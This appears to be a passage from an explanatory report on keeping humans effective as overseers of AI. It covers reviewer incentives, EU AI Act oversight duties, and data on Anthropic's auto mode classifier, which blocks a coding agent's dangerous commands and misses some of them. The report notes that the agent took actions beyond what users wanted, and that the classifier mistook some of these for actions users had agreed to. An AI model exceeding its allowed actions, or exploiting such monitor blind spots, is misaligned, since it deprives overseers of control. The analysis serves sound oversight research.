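Suppose, as a simplified example, that a careful check takes ten cents' worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors, while a careless one catches none. The employer can see only whether the final output is right, and pays a bonus when it is. If the AI's error rate is p, careful checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the bonus by 0.8p, so the bonus must be at least $0.10 ÷ (0.8p) to make the effort worthwhile.

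| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus for each correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.25 |
| 1% | $12.50 |
| 0.1% | $125 |

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. An employer could offset the bonus by cutting basic pay, but few people would accept a job where they could lose $125 over a single error that even a careful check misses one time in five.

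According to Knowledge at Wharton, a company might respond by delaying the better AI, using it without human checks, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It could also plant errors in the AI's outputs. If 10% of outputs contained one and the bonus also depended on these errors, the smallest bonus for an AI with a 0.1% error rate would fall from $125 to about $1.25. The planted errors would have to closely resemble real ones.

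An AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks is also easier to oversee than one that fails at random, because people know where to look for errors. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

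Higher pay would not have given these participants more time, and close oversight can be tiring. Hallsworth describes a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Employers who want careful checks may need to give reviewers fewer cases as well as reward them for catching errors.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and policing. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and override the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands would usually fall outside these rules.

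The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 26 of the Act requires overseers to be competent, so Hallsworth goes too far in complaining that the Act doesn't address whether they will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, makes the fairer criticism that the Act largely assumes a stable relationship between people's competence and what the machine can do. Neither of the Act's articles on oversight sets a minimum amount of practice, a date for retesting or a detection rate that overseers must reach. American reactor operators, by contrast, must work a minimum number of shifts and pass an operating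 test every year.

A regulator could still read Article 26 as imposing a continuing duty, because an overseer who has lost the skill no longer has the necessary competence. But an employer could not tell when that had happened without regular tests. The duty to stay alert to automation bias may not achieve much either, since training and instructions have not prevented the bias. Gaube and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so nobody knows how to guarantee what lawmakers are asking for.

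### How much human skill will employers still need?

Employers may be able to rely less on human skill if software does more of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The published totals also show to what extent people and software caught the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
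| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

An inattentive person is a poor backup for auto mode. Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and adding the testers' checks would have raised that to 943. The testers caught only six (5%) of the commands that auto mode missed. If they had done as well on these as on the others, they would have caught about 17, so commands that were hard for auto mode were probably hard for people too.

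Mitchell and colleagues object that better tools won't solve the problem, because explanations and activity logs help only people who read them critically. This is a good argument against giving overseers more to read, but it applies less to a classifier that blocks an action without asking anyone. Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks for properties that require no judgement.

Auto mode still makes mistakes that a careful person might catch. In an earlier test, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Users don't need rare technical expertise to say what they meant, but they do need to understand what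 the command would do, and that knowledge may fade. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A second checker can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checkers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, but only 60% if they missed the same ones. One developer in Dhanorkar's study gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, which is justified only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

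Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight among people with different information. One person might check individual outputs while another looks for patterns across weeks of results. The second person could notice that a system had started to fail more often even if no single failure looked alarming. This division reduces the skill each reviewer needs, but someone still has to be able to recognise a serious case when the pattern suggests one.

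Pausing the system is another option when delay does little harm. If Claude Code is running with no user available and reaches the limit on blocked actions, it stops. The employer can then find someone qualified to decide what to do next, which reduces the need to keep skilled people in reserve. This works for a programming task that can wait until morning, but it doesn't help a message reviewer who has to judge whether a user is about to attack someone, because the attack could happen during the pause.
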